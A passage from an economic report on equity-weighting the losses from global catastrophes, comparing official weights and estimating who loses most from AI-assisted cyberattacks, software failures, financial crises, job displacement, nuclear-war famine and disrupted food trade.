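where e is the percentage by which well-being rises when income rises by 1%. As an illustration, take a person whose life satisfaction is 5 and rises by one point whenever the logarithm of income rises by one. For that person η is 1 and e is 0.2, so the combined figure is 1 + 0.48 × 0.2, or about 1.1. The British survey is thus a reason to use slightly stronger weights than a utilitarian would. Mistaking 0.48 for η would make them much weaker.

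### What governments have adopted

The United States briefly had the most explicit official weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance for analysing regulations, and set η at 1.4 with median American income as the reference. A dollar counted 2.6 times as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median, and 0.38 times as much for a household on twice the median.

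Agencies did not have to use these weights. Rennels and Errickson, in *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, explain that an agency that used them had to apply them to every cost and benefit, and could present the weighted result as its main analysis or alongside an unweighted one. The circular made an exception for deaths. Agencies already valued every life at the same amount, whatever the person's income. This favours the poor compared with values based on what each person could pay, so adding weights would have counted the same concern twice.

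*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) dates the withdrawal of the 2023 circular to January 2025. According to Kenkel, who had criticised the draft, an executive order rescinded the circular and reinstated the 2003 version. The American government has therefore abandoned the weighting method that produced the eightfold rise in the social cost of carbon.

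European governments have applied equity weights mainly to climate damage. Del Campo and colleagues report that Britain's first official estimates of the social cost of carbon, in 2002, used η = 1, and that the German Environment Agency adopted an equity-weighted cost with the same η in 2019. Layard and Oparina describe life satisfaction as the implicit objective of the Green Book, the British Treasury's general guide to appraising policy. They note that well-being evaluations usually count each point of improvement equally, however satisfied the recipient already is.

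### The efficiency objection

Many economists would keep distribution out of the calculation. They argue that weights can justify wasteful projects, so a government should choose the projects that create the most value in unweighted dollars and help the poor through taxes and benefits.

Suppose a precaution costs $3,000 and prevents a $1,000 loss to someone living on $2,000. With η = 1 the weight is 6.5, so the benefit counts as $6,500. The precaution passes the test if people on the world-average income pay for it. But those people could instead give the poorer person $1,500 in cash. The recipient would be $500 better off than with the precaution, and the payers would save $1,500.

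Critics add that there is no agreed set of weights, so officials who choose one impose their own ethical views. All past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the American weights, and Kenkel argued that the draft circular no longer described standard efficiency-based analysis.

The argument depends on the cash being paid. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation that supported optional weights, gives an example of analysts setting distribution aside. In 2019 the federal government proposed to restrict eligibility for food assistance. Its regulatory analysis recorded billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, so the main comparison of costs and benefits left out the costs to people losing assistance. Equitable Growth argues that policymakers should see those costs in the main comparison.

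Compensation is harder still between countries, because no world government can tax one population to support another. In disaster A, fully replacing the poor group's $1.6 trillion loss would take 3% of what the rich group has left. With η = 1, that payment would reduce the weighted total from $24.7 trillion to $14.6 trillion, but the lower figure applies only if the rich group is likely to pay. A catastrophe that disables banks or public agencies could also make such payments impossible.

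The efficiency objection is therefore a strong reason to compare any precaution with direct help for the people it would protect, but only a weak reason to value an uncompensated loss as if it had been compensated.

### Weights that cancel existing inequality

Some climate models include diminishing marginal utility but use Negishi weights to prevent it from affecting comparisons between countries. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, examines how these weights work and what difference they make.

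Start with a planner who adds up everyone's utility, multiplying the utility of each person in group i by a welfare weight ω_i:

W = Σ N_i × ω_i × u(c_i).

If every ω_i equals one, an extra dollar adds c_i^(−η) to the total. It adds more when it goes to a poor person, so the planner would keep moving money from rich to poor until everyone consumed the same amount. Modellers who regard such transfers as politically impossible can stop this by setting

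ω_i = 1 / u′(c_i) = c_i^η.

An extra dollar then adds c_i^η × c_i^(−η) = 1 to the total, whoever receives it, so no transfer can raise the total. Because the weights depend on consumption, which depends on the policy the model selects, the modeller solves the model repeatedly and updates the weights until they stop changing.

These weights exactly cancel the equity weights described earlier. In the three-group world, they make a rich person's utility count 30 times as much as a poor person's when η = 1, and 900 times when η = 2. In the 12-region climate model that Lang uses, where η = 1.5, Africa's weight in 2025 is about 1/70 of the United States' weight.

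Lang finds that the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 is $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide with Negishi weights and $29 when everyone's utility counts equally. The difference comes from Africa, which has the highest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest-growing population. Removing Africa from the equally weighted calculation gives almost the same carbon prices as Negishi weights. If each region can have its own price, equal weighting leads to $338 in the United States and $5 in Africa, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

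An increase from $25 to $29 is small compared with the eightfold rise in the social cost of carbon. That rise depended heavily on using American income as the reference. Lang's planner also weights the cost of cutting emissions, part of which falls on poor countries. The cost of precautions against AI disasters would be weighted in the same way if poor countries helped to pay for them.

Defenders of Negishi weights say they are meant for prediction rather than ethical judgement. William Nordhaus, who developed the model, has said that its maximisation has no compelling ethical meaning if the existing distribution is unacceptable. The weights reproduce what competitive markets would do if nobody redistributed income, and large transfers between countries are indeed rare. Lang replies that a modeller can forbid transfers as a constraint and still count everyone's welfare equally. Critics also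 point out that these models are inconsistent, because they treat a dollar as worth less to richer future generations but not to richer people alive today.

Negishi weights are therefore defensible for simulating a market, but not for measuring the harm a catastrophe does. They also cancel only the inequality that exists when the modeller sets them. If they stay fixed at their levels before disaster A, losing 40% of one's consumption still does more harm per dollar than losing 10%. With η = 1 and the correction for large losses, the total is $17.3 trillion instead of $15.6 trillion.

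### What a national government owes to foreigners

Even someone who accepts equity weights for the world as a whole may doubt that a national government should use them. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, point out that the British government answers to the people of Britain, while the usual weights assume a planner for the whole world. With world-average income as the reference, that planner values harm to Europeans less than Europeans would. A government that used these weights only for climate policy would value an illness caused by climate change below the same illness caused by air pollution.

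Anthoff and Tol propose four alternatives, all of which value domestic losses at their full domestic amount. For a disaster that lasts a single year, three of them fit one formula:

home loss + φ × Σ (c_home / c_foreign)^η × foreign loss,

where φ is how much the government cares about a foreigner's welfare compared with a citizen's. Under "sovereignty" φ is zero, and foreign losses do not count. Under "altruism" φ lies between zero and one, and Anthoff and Tol use 0.1. A "good neighbour" gives full weight to the harm that its own actions cause abroad, so φ is one. The remaining alternative, "compensation", obliges the government to pay foreigners for the damage it causes. Foreign losses then count at their plain dollar value, because that is what the government has to pay.

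With η = 1 and future welfare discounted at 1% a year, the cost to the United States of emitting a tonne of carbon ranges from $0.91 under sovereignty to $125.27 for a good neighbour, with $13.35 under altruism and $33.76 under compensation. The usual world-planner weights give $27.86. For sub-Saharan Africa, the good-neighbour cost is $4.02, because a dollar is worth much more to people there than to Americans.

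This objection concerns whose losses a government should count, and it does not show that a dollar matters equally to rich and poor. A rich country that accepts responsibility for harm abroad uses larger weights than a world planner would. Del Campo and colleagues add that using a lower η for foreigners than for citizens conflicts with the principle that all people count equally. Anthoff and Tol's φ represents such partiality explicitly, so it isn't concealed in a lower η. For example, a donor with η = 1 and φ = 0.1 will give to someone 30 times poorer only if at least a third of each dollar arrives. An observer who assumed that the donor was impartial would infer an η of about 0.3.

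A good-neighbour government would count foreign losses from a disaster caused by its own AI policies, but not from one that started elsewhere. An altruistic government would count both at a reduced rate.

### What each position implies for disaster A

The table applies the different values of η to disaster A, using world-average income as the reference and omitting the correction for large losses. The last column compares A with disaster B, which has the same dollar cost but takes an equal percentage from everyone.

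| Position | Effective η | Total for A | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dollar sum, or Negishi weights | 0 | $15.6 trillion | 1.0 times as bad |
| Lower foreign-aid estimates | 0.5 | $17.1 trillion | 1.3 |
| Higher foreign-aid estimates | 0.7 | $19.2 trillion | 1.4 |
| German Environment Agency | 1 | $24.7 trillion | 1.6 |
| Withdrawn American circular | 1.4 | $38.5 trillion | 1.8 |
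| Top of the usual range from tax systems | 2 | $89.0 trillion | 2.1 |

The totals differ almost sixfold, but the comparison with B varies only about twofold.

For the national positions, each income group stands for a single country whose government uses η = 1. The good-neighbour and compensation rows assume that this country caused the disaster. Each column is in dollars as valued by that country's citizens.

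| Position | Rich country | Middle country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | $6.0 trillion | $8.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Altruism (φ = 0.1) | $16.8 trillion | $8.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Compensation | $15.6 trillion | $15.6 trillion | $15.6 trillion |
| Good neighbour | $114.0 trillion | $15.2 trillion | $3.8 trillion |

The three good-neighbour figures express the same welfare loss in different money. The rich country's good-neighbour figure is 19 times its sovereignty figure, so its government could justify spending 19 times as much to prevent the disaster. Sovereignty can also reverse the ranking of disasters. Disaster C costs the rich country $12.0 trillion, so a government that counted only its own citizens' losses would consider C twice as bad as A, although C is less harmful at every positive value of η.

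## Who loses most when payment systems, finance or digital infrastructure fail

The poor lost the largest share in disaster A, and the rich did in disaster C. A failure of digital or financial systems could follow either pattern, because rich countries depend more on these systems but poor countries have fewer ways of coping when they fail. We cannot tell from general reasoning which effect is larger.

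### Exposure and resilience

Exposure is how much of an economy depends on the system that fails. A farmer who sells for cash, for example, loses little on the day card payments stop. Internet access is a rough measure of exposure. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* puts access at 27% in low-income, 52% in lower-middle-income, 80% in upper-middle-income and 93% in high-income countries.

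Resilience is how fast an economy recovers and whether people can borrow or get help in the meantime. Poor countries are less resilient because they have weaker social protection, more informal work and little spare money in public budgets.

The income elasticity of damage (ξ) combines the two. Suppose that when income is 1% higher, the exposed part of the economy is a% larger as a share of the whole, and the proportional damage to that part is b% smaller. Then

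ξ = 1 + a − b.

Poor countries lose the larger share only if b is greater than a, meaning that their lack of resilience outweighs their lower exposure. If exposure were proportional to internet access, the exposed part of a low-income economy would have to suffer 3.4 times as much damage as the exposed part of a high-income economy for the two to lose the same share.

The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics* compares an index of countries' exposure to cyberattack, built from 23 economic, political and technical variables, with an index of their commitments to cybersecurity. High-income countries are mostly very exposed and well protected, while low-income countries mostly score below the median on both measures. Several middle-income countries have above-median exposure and below-median protection, which may put them at the highest risk. If so, the share lost would rise with income and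 then fall, which no single value of ξ can describe.

### A modelled attack on the payments system

The most detailed regional estimate comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business worldwide, and measured the damage as GDP lost over five years in 107 countries. Each country's recovery time depends on its economic structure, exposure and resilience. The attack need not involve AI, but an AI-assisted attack on payments would do its damage in the same way.

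The scenario has three levels of severity. The mildest costs the world $2.2 trillion and has a probability of 3.32%, the middle one has a probability of 0.50%, and the most extreme costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. The probability-weighted average loss is $3.5 trillion if an attack occurs, and $140 billion including the chance of no attack. These averages imply that the middle case costs about $9 trillion.

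The probabilities are hard to interpret because Lloyd's describes them as covering the next five years but also calls the mildest attack a 1-in-30-year event. An event that rare has a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If the percentages are annual, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times $140 billion.

Lloyd's divides the $3.5 trillion average loss among eight regions. The table expresses each region's loss as a share of five years' GDP and applies equity weights, with world-average income as the reference. The GDP and population figures, which count Turkey in Europe and Mexico in Latin America, are rounded approximations for 2023, so the shares and weighted totals are illustrative.

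| Region | Five-year loss | GDP per year | People | Loss share | Weighted loss, η = 1 | Weighted loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $41.6 billion | $2.8 trillion | 1,450 million | 0.30% | $284 billion | $1,940 billion |
| Asia Pacific | $537.1 billion | $16.5 trillion | 2,950 million | 0.65% | $1,266 billion | $2,986 billion |
| Caribbean | $10.8 billion | $0.4 trillion | 45 million | 0.54% | $16 billion | $24 billion |
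| Europe | $962.4 billion | $27.0 trillion | 830 million | 0.71% | $390 billion | $158 billion |
| Greater China | $509.7 billion | $19.0 trillion | 1,440 million | 0.54% | $509 billion | $509 billion |
| Latin America | $134.4 billion | $6.3 trillion | 620 million | 0.43% | $174 billion | $226 billion |
| Middle East | $119.3 billion | $3.5 trillion | 290 million | 0.68% | $130 billion | $142 billion |
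| North America | $1,127.5 billion | $30.0 trillion | 375 million | 0.75% | $186 billion | $31 billion |
| World | $3,442.8 billion | $105.5 trillion | 8,000 million | 0.65% | $2,957 billion | $6,016 billion |

Africa loses the smallest share of its income and North America the largest. Over five years the attack costs about $29 per person in Africa and $3,000 per person in North America, a much wider gap than the gap in their incomes. Weighting with η = 1 therefore lowers the total world loss by 14%. A line fitted through the eight regions gives a ξ of about 1.2.

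Weighting with η = 2 raises the attack's total loss, but it would raise the total even more, to $8.6 trillion, if every country lost the same percentage. The attack's weighted loss is 30% lower than that. Africa's share still rises from 1% of the dollar loss to 32% of the weighted loss.

The extreme case costs almost the same as disasters A, B and C ($15.6 trillion each), but the loss is spread over five years and is only 3% of world output over that period. If it followed the same regional pattern, its weighted total would be about $13.7 trillion with η = 1 and $28 trillion with η = 2.

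### How much the regional pattern can bear

Lloyd's chose the 107 countries to reflect where its market does business, so the missing ones are probably poorer than average. If the modelled African countries produce only part of the continent's GDP, dividing their loss by all of Africa's GDP understates the share lost. But even if they produced just half of it, the share would be 0.59%, still below North America's.

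Regional averages also hide differences between countries, such as Japan and India, which are both in Asia Pacific. Lloyd's puts Japan's loss at about $200 billion, nearly 1% of its GDP, while the rest of the region loses about 0.55%. Treating Japan separately lowers the world total with η = 1 from $2.96 trillion to $2.8 trillion, so a finer breakdown strengthens the result here.

A more serious weakness is that GDP measures production, while equity weights apply to consumption. A household with savings or a credit card can keep spending through a bad month. A household with neither has to cut back at once, so the same fall in GDP harms it more.

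The conclusion depends on the estimate for Africa. With η = 1, weighting would leave the world total unchanged if Africa's loss were $125 billion (about 0.9% of its GDP) instead of $41.6 billion. An error that large is possible in a model of an event that has never happened. Digital payments are also spreading quickly in developing countries, which raises their exposure, so a scenario from 2023 may already be out of date.

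### AI and unequal defences

AI may make poor countries more vulnerable than the 2023 scenario implies. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI matters more for finding the same weakness in many places at once than for inventing new kinds of attack. Banks around the world run on the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source code, so one flaw can expose hundreds of them. Attackers using AI may exploit that flaw before anyone has installed the fix.

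Emerging and developing economies share this infrastructure with advanced economies, so according to the note their exposure is similar. But their defences are weaker, because their banks and regulators have less money, fewer staff and less access to the most advanced defensive AI. They may be slow to install a fix even when the supplier provides one promptly. Many of them also buy custom-built financial software from small vendors, who take longer to repair it.

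Custom-built software has an advantage too, because AI is less effective against systems it has rarely seen. Adrian and colleagues list this as a mitigating factor, along with compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit the damage from an unfixed weakness. They expect differences in defence to matter more as attack tools spread. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attackers may target regions with weaker defences.

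Attacks are also getting cheaper. *A Mythos moment*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), estimates that a full attack costs $5,000–$10,000 in computing with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected partners, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. Defenders can use the same tools, and monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. But defenders have to protect every system all the time, because an attacker needs only one way in.

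Aldasoro and colleagues do not discuss poor countries separately, but two consequences for them seem likely. A small bank in a poor country was seldom worth attacking when an attack took weeks of expert work, but it may be now that an attack can cost $100. Defence also increasingly requires computing power, which costs roughly the same everywhere and so takes a larger share of a poor country's budget. According to the World Bank, governments in the United States and Canada already spend more than $30 per person a year on cybersecurity, while those in India and Mexico spend less than $1.

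None of this evidence quantifies losses. The IMF and the Bank for International Settlements give good reasons to expect a larger b in the formula above, and perhaps a smaller a, but they do not show that b now exceeds a. Their arguments justify considering values of ξ below the 1.2 implied by the Lloyd's scenario.

### What past failures cost

Recorded losses are much smaller than those in the scenario, and researchers have rarely broken them down by country. Three cases still show how much the distribution of losses can vary.

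In 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a data-destroying program, through M.E.Doc, an accounting package used by about 80% of Ukrainian businesses and state institutions. Euromaidan Press' *Money is not always the answer* (2017) reported that NotPetya reached 65 countries, but that three-quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine, where officials estimated that it hit one computer in ten. The usual estimate of Ukraine's loss is 0.5% of GDP.

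Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces that figure to Ukraine's finance minister, who offered it as the "boldest assumption". It does not seem to be based on any method. Johansmeyer treats the corresponding $560 million as an upper limit and suggests the true loss could be as low as $200 million, or about 0.2% of GDP.

The worldwide cost was around $10 billion, much of it borne by large companies such as Merck, Maersk and FedEx. Ukraine had most of the infections but at most about 6% of the dollar loss, or $560 million. Its income per person was then about a quarter of the world average, so with η = 1 that loss would count as roughly $2.3 billion. If the other $9.4 billion fell on people with about four times the world average income, it would count as a similar amount, and Ukraine would account for about half of the weighted harm.

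The companies that NotPetya hit passed losses on to their customers. The World Bank cites research that puts those customers' losses at more than $7.3 billion, four times the initial fall in profits at the companies themselves. Counting only the direct victims can miss most of the damage and misidentify the countries that bear it.

A 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government shut down key public systems and cost an estimated 2.4% of annual GDP, according to the World Bank. That is about five times the highest estimate of Ukraine's loss from NotPetya as a share of GDP, and far above the 0.3% of American GDP that Johansmeyer gives for the worst cyber catastrophes since 1998, two computer worms of 2003 and 2004. A small state that runs its tax and customs offices on a few central systems may be that fragile, but estimates for single countries are rough and 2.4% could be too high. Costa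 Rica's income per person was close to the world average, so its equity weight is about one.

The World Bank also finds that the average publicly known cyber incident does more economic damage in developing countries than in rich ones. About 70% of these incidents hit high-income countries, which produce somewhat over 60% of world output, so attacks seem to occur roughly in proportion to GDP. The data have a large gap, however, because private companies in many developing countries do not have to disclose attacks.

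In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. Because this was an accident, it is the closest parallel to an AI system that spreads an error by mistake. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of all Windows machines crashed (Doan and Day, 2024), but the outage still disrupted airports, hospitals and banks because large organisations had bought the software. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

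Those 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost an estimated $5.4 billion, or about 0.02% of American GDP. The worldwide cost may have been $15 billion, about 0.01% of world GDP, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike's IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024). The largest American companies alone bore 36% of the estimated total, while the whole American economy produces about 26% of world output. No published breakdown by country exists, but the customer list suggests a ξ above 1.

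In all three cases, who lost most depended on who used the software. M.E.Doc was a Ukrainian product, and CrowdStrike's was an expensive one sold to large companies. If a widely used AI model failed, the losses would fall on the businesses built around it, which at present are mainly in rich countries. The losses would not fall mainly on rich countries if the model was a cheap one that developing countries had adopted for tax collection or mobile payments.

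### When a failure becomes a financial crisis

A cyberattack can cause a wider collapse if people stop trusting banks. The World Bank describes the danger of a "cyber run", in which an attack rapidly undermines the banking sector's finances and operations. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned in August 2026 that AI-driven attacks could undermine confidence across the whole market. A crash in the price of AI companies could also start a crisis, even without an attack.

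The 2008 financial crisis is the best guide to how a financial failure would affect poor countries. Banks in the poorest countries owned few of the American mortgage investments that caused it, so most of the damage arrived indirectly. Rich countries bought less, and the volume of world trade fell by more than a tenth in 2009. Commodity exporters sold less and received lower prices. Migrants who lost work sent less money home, and recorded remittances to developing countries fell by about 5%. Investors moved money out of emerging markets and into dollars, which weakened local currencies and made foreign debts harder to repay.

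Rich countries nevertheless lost a larger share of their output. Their combined GDP shrank by more than 3% in 2009, while sub-Saharan Africa's kept growing, though more slowly. Between 2007 and 2009, the growth rate fell by about six percentage points in advanced economies and by roughly half as much in sub-Saharan Africa. If one place has 30 times the income of another and loses twice as large a share of it, ξ is about 1.2, as in the payments scenario.

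Middle-income countries had the worst falls in output. Ukraine's economy shrank by about 15% in 2009 and Armenia's by about 14%. Both were tied closely enough to the world economy to lose export earnings, remittances and foreign loans at once, and neither could borrow cheaply to replace them. The United States, where the financial crisis began, could finance a large stimulus because investors wanted its debt.

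The fall in output also understates the harm to poor households in a slump, since many were already spending everything they had. In the 2008 crisis, poor countries' banks mostly kept working. An AI-related crisis could be harder on these countries if attacks disabled their banks at the same time as their exports fell.

### When AI displaces workers

An economic collapse could also begin with lost jobs. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The foreword gives much higher figures, less than a tenth for the first group and more than a third for the second, but the ratio is similar. Most workers in poorer countries farm, trade or do other manual work that current AI cannot take over.

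If losses were proportional to these job shares, high-income countries would lose about three times as large a fraction of their income. Their average incomes are about eight times as high, so ξ would be around 1.5.

Several things could make this number too low. The exposed jobs in developing countries are mostly in offices, finance and software, so they probably account for a larger share of earnings than of employment. AI can also destroy jobs abroad by removing the reason for outsourcing. On one large freelance platform, work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, although the World Bank notes that other studies found increases in outsourcing or no measurable effect. For India and the Philippines, where call centres and back-office work have been an important source of growth, this indirect loss could exceed the direct one.

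The newspaper Dawn reported that a joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank concluded that disruption may reach developing countries before productivity gains do. Workers whose jobs AI can automate usually have internet access, while many workers it could help do not. People who lose work in developing countries are also less likely to have unemployment insurance.

### Plausible elasticities

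The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody appears to have estimated ξ for this kind of failure. If one country has ten times another's income, ξ = 0.5 means the poorer country loses about three times as large a share of its income as the richer one, and ξ = 1.5 means the reverse. The last column compares each failure with a loss of the same total dollar size that takes an equal percentage of every country's income, using η = 1 and a variance of log income of 1.

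| Kind of failure | Plausible ξ | Main evidence | Harm compared with an equal-percentage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a global payments system | 1.0 to 1.3 | Lloyd's scenario, with room for error in Africa's loss | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| Error in software used mainly by large companies | 1.0 to 1.5 | CrowdStrike's customers | 0.6 to 1.0 times |
| Many attacks on weakly defended countries | 0.5 to 1.0 | Costa Rica, the World Bank's comparison of incidents, and the IMF's warnings | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
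| Financial collapse that begins in rich countries | 0.8 to 1.3 | The 2008 crisis, with allowance for damage to poor countries' own banks | 0.7 to 1.2 times |
| Rapid loss of jobs to AI | 1.0 to 1.5 | Shares of jobs that AI could automate, with allowance for lost outsourcing | 0.6 to 1.0 times |

For most of these failures, equity weighting with η = 1 therefore leaves the total about the same or reduces it. With η = 2, it raises the total unless ξ is 1.5 or higher.

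Most of this evidence comes from losses of a few percent of GDP or less. In a much larger failure, poor countries' low exposure would protect them less, because even a cash economy depends on fuel, fertiliser and medicine that importers buy through banks. Income losses can also cause deaths, especially if food supplies fail, and GDP does not measure those deaths.

The worst-hit economies in these examples, Ukraine, Armenia and Costa Rica, were all middle-income. A ξ near 1 does not rule out this pattern, because heavy losses in the middle may leave the comparison between rich and poor unchanged. In the three-group world, the middle group has 5 billion of the 8 billion people, so a calculation for a digital or financial failure should give that group its own loss share instead of deriving one from ξ.

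## Who loses most from war, food shortage and broken trade

A country that makes few digital payments can still go hungry if a distant war or power failure stops ships from bringing grain, fuel and fertiliser. Food shocks therefore tend to hurt poor countries more than the software and finance failures described above do. The largest modelled food disasters, however, damage harvests most in rich countries. Who goes hungry then depends on whether trade continues and who can pay.

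None of the models below has AI as the cause of the disaster, so they are relevant to an AI catastrophe only if AI starts a war or disables infrastructure on the scale they describe.

### How a distant shock causes hunger

When a large grain exporter loses its harvest or its ports, importers compete for what is left and the world price rises. Some other exporters then ban exports to keep food cheap at home. Each ban takes more grain off the world market, which raises the price again and gives other governments a reason to ban exports too.

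Rising food prices do more harm to households that spend a larger share of their budget on food. If prices rise by 20%, a poor family that spends half its budget on food needs 10% more money to buy the same things, while a richer family that spends a tenth needs 2% more. The poor family probably eats the cheapest staples already, so it can't switch to something cheaper. It has to skip meals, take children out of school, or sell the animals and tools it needs to earn a living.

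Governments can reduce the harm with grain reserves, subsidies or cash payments, but poor countries have less of all three. They also cannot import food without foreign currency. In 2022 about 60% of low-income countries were already in debt distress or at high risk of it.

However, many poor households grow food. Those that sell more of it than they buy gain from higher food prices, and subsistence farmers are partly protected unless the same shock makes fertiliser unaffordable.

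### The 2022 food-price shock

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two countries supplied nearly 30% of the world's wheat exports and more than half of its sunflower oil exports. In March the food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reached a record, about a third higher than a year earlier. Indonesia banned palm oil exports in April and India banned most wheat exports in May. At their peak, export restrictions covered about 17% of the calories traded worldwide.

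The 2022 wheat harvest was a record, and the world did not run short. Blocked ports, expensive fuel and fear of shortage still raised prices, but by December the index was back below its level of a year earlier.

Food takes about 40% of consumer spending in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in advanced economies. If shop prices rose by the same percentage in both, African households would lose 2.4 times as large a share of their purchasing power. With a thirtyfold gap in income, that implies an income elasticity of damage (ξ) of about 0.75. The true figure is probably lower, because shoppers in rich countries pay mostly for processing, packaging and transport, so more expensive grain raises their food bills less. If shop prices rose twice as fast in Africa, ξ would be about 0.5. With η = 1 and a variance of log income of 1, these two values of ξ would make a food-price shock 1.3 to 1.6 times as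 bad as a loss of the same total dollar size that took an equal percentage of everyone's income.

The FAO expected low-income countries to spend about as much on food imports in 2022 as in 2021 but get 10% less food. Its first estimates for 2022 showed 11 million more undernourished people in Africa and 12 million fewer in Asia. Drought and local wars account for part of the African increase. Asia's largest countries also grow most of their own staples, and China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks.

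### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could reduce food production. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for about a decade. In 2022 researchers linked a climate model to crop and fishery models to simulate six such wars. They assumed that all food trade stops and that people eat the stored food in the first year. They calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year if it gave a minimum of 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest.

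The smallest war modelled, between India and Pakistan, produces 5 million tonnes of soot, kills 27 million people directly and leaves 255 million without food. A larger war between the same countries produces 37 million tonnes, kills 127 million directly and leaves 2.1 billion without food. A war between Russia and the United States and its allies produces 150 million tonnes, kills 360 million directly and leaves 5.3 billion without food, out of the 6.7 billion people in the countries modelled.

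The table shows how the food available within some of these countries would change in the second year if people ate half the grain now fed to livestock.

| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 37 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −60% | −99% |
| France | +59% | +16% | −99% |
| Russia | +25% | −88% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −75% | −100% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −12% | −84% |
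| India | −1% | −5% | −65% |
| World | +14% | −28% | −77% |

After the smallest war, Americans would have more food than before, because the country would keep the grain it now exports and feed less grain to animals. Poor countries have much less grain to divert in this way. After the 37-million-tonne war, the diverted grain would not be enough for the United States, because cooling does the most damage at high northern latitudes, where the growing season is already short. India is warm enough to keep growing most of its food. The figures exclude blast damage and radioactive contamination, which would hurt India and Pakistan badly if they were the countries at war.

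Countries that import much of their food are vulnerable even if their own harvests shrink only slightly, and the simulations show severe shortages in Africa and the Middle East once trade stops. Even with normal harvests, a complete halt to trade would leave about 5% of the world's population, or some 350 million people, without enough food. If trade continued, buyers in richer countries with failed harvests could outbid poor people in India for Indian rice.

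With up to 47 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally. Most of the deaths in the smaller wars therefore depend on how countries distribute food. The simulations leave out new crops and emergency foods, which could save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory also dispute the amount of soot, arguing that much less of it would rise high enough to cool the climate for years.

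### Losing electricity, fertiliser and farm machinery

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models a worldwide loss of electricity that shuts down the factories producing fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. The possible causes it lists are high-altitude nuclear explosions, solar storms, an extreme pandemic and coordinated cyberattacks. AI could help attackers carry out the cyberattacks. However, damage limited to software might be easier to repair than damage to large transformers, which take one to two years to replace.

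The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and estimated how the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then modelled the loss of these inputs in two phases. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser, but electric and diesel irrigation pumps stop. From the second year, they have only manure, draft animals and whatever irrigation works without power.

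Wheat yields fall by 37% in the first year and 48% in the second, maize by 30% and 48%, rice by 32% and 35%, and soybeans by 15% and 42%. In heavily industrialised areas such as Central Europe, losses can reach 75%.

Africa's average loss is about 26% in both phases. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first phase and 48% in the second, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. African farmers lose less in the long run because they use few of these inputs. They have no advantage over European farmers in the first year because European farmers can use up their stocks.

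The estimate for Africa is also the least certain. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out many African cells because data were missing, and their model predicts low yields poorly. They expect real losses to be larger overall because they could not include seed supply or farmers' unfamiliarity with older methods. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a 60% fall.

### When exporters have less to sell

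*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) followed these harvest losses through the trade network. It started with crop trade in 2022 and reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest in each of two scenarios, the second phase of the infrastructure loss and the nuclear war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot.

The infrastructure loss cuts most countries' wheat imports by 20–30%, and those of some countries in Africa and Europe by 40–60%. The nuclear war cuts most countries' food imports by 50–100%, because Russia, Canada and the United States lose so much of their harvest. Australia is then the only major wheat exporter left. The rice trade falls less, because India, the largest exporter, would still be warm enough to grow it.

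An infrastructure loss least affects countries that farm with few industrial inputs, and these countries seldom export much food. The countries that supply importers have the most production to lose, so importers lose food even if their own farms escape the damage.

The assumption that exports fall only in proportion to the harvest is optimistic for importers. In an illustrative case, an exporter grows 100 units of grain, uses 60 and sells 40 to a poorer country that grows 60 itself. The exporter's harvest then falls by 48%, as in North America, and the importer's falls by 26%, as in Africa.

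| | Rich exporter | Poor importer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of harvest | 48% | 26% |
| Loss of food if exports fall in line with the harvest | 48% | 35% |
| Loss of food if the exporter bans exports | 13% | 56% |

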